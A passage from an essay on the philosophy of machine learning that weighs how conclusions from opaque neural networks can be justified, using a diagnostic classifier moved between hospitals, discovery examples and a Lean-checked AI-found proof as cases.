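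The later paper extends the argument to regularisation. A researcher arranges classes in order of capacity and picks the function that minimises the training error plus a penalty for its class. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100 and 10,000 examples, fitting the largest class without a penalty gives an error margin of 10.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, leaving out constants. With the penalty, the margin is 5.7 points if the best function is already in the 25th class, and 10.4 points if it is only in the 100th. The penalty can therefore reduce the margin much more than it can increase it, and the argument doesn't assume that the world is simple.

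This is a good reply to the charge that Occam's razor is circular, but it doesn't yet cover these networks. Sterkenburg makes no claim about dropout or early stopping, and defers discussion of large networks that fit every example without a penalty. Compression bounds apply similar reasoning to trained networks, but most of them hold for altered copies rather than the networks themselves. All these guarantees also assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, so they don't cover the second hospital.

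### Local facts and complex models

John Norton rejects general rules of induction, including a preference for simplicity. In his material theory, facts about a subject justify inferences about it. For example, a few samples are enough to establish the melting point of all bismuth, because samples of a chemical element generally melt at the same temperature, but not that of all wax, because waxes are mixtures.

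In *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, Spelda and Stritecky apply this theory to neural networks. They rely on the lottery ticket hypothesis. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed it after finding that large networks often contain much smaller ones that learn about as well when trained alone from the same starting weights. Spelda and Stritecky argue that removing the unneeded connections adapts a general architecture to its subject. The inference then depends on facts about that subject, which the training data reflect, rather than on a universal preference for simplicity.

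One weakness is that removing connections shows which ones the network needs, but not which facts about the disease make them useful. Spelda and Stritecky also limit their argument to data from one fixed distribution. For cases where the distribution changes, they use Gerhard Schurz's theory, which justifies choosing between prediction methods by their past success.

Norton's idea is more helpful when doctors apply it directly to the two hospitals. If they can establish that the disease looks the same on both hospitals' scans, and that the classifier relies on that appearance, they have a reason to expect similar detection rates.

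Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, explains why conclusions from a neural network are harder to justify than those from an established scientific theory. Scientists estimate a theory's error partly by comparing it with serious alternatives. They mostly agree on what these are, because good theories make few assumptions and apply them to many phenomena. A network's assumptions include every detail that might change its predictions, even the starting weights, since nobody has shown that such details don't matter. With so many assumptions, it is hard even to define the set of serious alternatives. Training a second network to flag doubtful predictions doesn't solve the problem, because the second network's reliability must also be justified.

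Scorzato does not ask anyone to follow every step of the computation. Nobody follows the millions of steps in a physics simulation either, but a few equations determine them all.

Scorzato also treats test accuracy as an estimate that depends on the model's own assumptions. This is overstated for patients like those in the test, but the comparison with science is fair when conditions change. Physicists can usually state in measurable terms where a theory applies, while developers of deep networks almost never can do so for their models. With such a statement, the second hospital could check whether the model applies to its patients.

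### Outputs that someone can check

Philosophers of science have long distinguished discovery, in which anything may suggest a hypothesis, from justification, in which evidence has to support it. Eamon Duede applies this distinction to neural networks and argues that their opacity is a problem mainly when researchers present a network's output as a finding, and not when the output only guides their search.

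In 2021, for example, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict one algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, well above chance, and three of the geometric properties mattered most to its predictions. This suggested a connection that mathematicians had not proved. The team's first conjecture about it was false, but after finding counterexamples they revised it and proved a theorem. The proof does not depend on the network, so doubts about the network do not affect the theorem.

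A network can also lead researchers to a simpler model. Phoebe DeVries and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the existing theory, and its predictions closely tracked a few known measures of stress in the ground. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo (2019) then matched its performance with a model that had only two parameters. Geologists can examine and criticise a model that small without knowing how the network worked.

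A poor guide does harm by leading researchers to overlook things, and checking its suggestions will not reveal what they missed. Scorzato makes the same point about applications. A developer can test suggested code, and a chemist can test a candidate drug, so the network only has to make the search more efficient. The network's reliability matters much more when a system must act immediately, or when someone needs to know how many cases it missed.

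Diagnoses can only partly be checked in this way. The first hospital can biopsy the 1,350 patients who tested positive and find the 450 who don't have the disease. The classifier also missed the disease in 100 of the 8,650 patients who tested negative, but the hospital won't find them because it doesn't biopsy patients who tested negative.

When a model's output is a mathematical proof, all of it can be checked. In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *The Quantum Insider* reported that the system, which the startup Physical Superintelligence built around a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis,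 wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that experts have gone through and understood it.

Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof that passes is equally good wherever it came from, even if the model produced a thousand faulty proofs first. We still have to trust Lean's small core program and the translation of the conjecture into Lean's language, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass. Experts can check the translation by comparing the formal statement with the one they had in mind.

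By reading the proof, the experts also come to understand why the theorem is true. Durán discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's contrast between proofs, which mathematicians can survey, and large computations, which have too many steps for anyone to examine. The model that found this proof is as opaque as the diagnostic classifier, but people could survey its output.

A forecast can't be checked this way. Suppose the same model gives a bill a 70% chance of becoming law. No certificate is available beforehand, and the vote won't show whether 70% was right, because either result was possible. If the model makes 100 independent, well-calibrated forecasts of 70%, between about 61 and 79 of the events should usually happen. A long record can therefore show that a model forecasts badly, but it supports the next forecast only if the new question resembles the old ones. The same problem arises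 when the classifier is moved to another hospital.

### The evidence each conclusion needs

| Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A theorem is true | A checked proof, and agreement that the formal statement is the intended one |
| A conjecture or drug is worth testing | Earlier suggestions that succeeded often enough to repay the effort |
| The classifier is about 94.5% accurate here | A random sample of local patients who played no part in building it |
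| Positive results are usually right at the new hospital | Follow-up of positive results there |
| The classifier rarely misses the disease | Follow-up of negative results too |
| This patient has the disease | A further test, or good data on very similar patients |
| A feature of the scan helps explain the disease | Evidence that the classifier uses it, and separate evidence linking it to the disease |
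| An event has a 70% chance | A record on similar questions, and reason to think that conditions have not changed |

Some of this evidence requires data from many patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the new hospital needs about 740 positives to measure the share that are correct to within 5 percentage points. At the rates in the example, it would have to screen about 12,600 patients to get that many. Missed cases are even harder to rule out. If doctors followed up 3,000 randomly chosen negatives and found no disease, they could conclude only that at most about one negative in 1,000 is wrong. A theory that predicted which differences between hospitals a classifier can tolerate would reduce the need for such data, but there isn't one yet, so the new hospital has to collect them.
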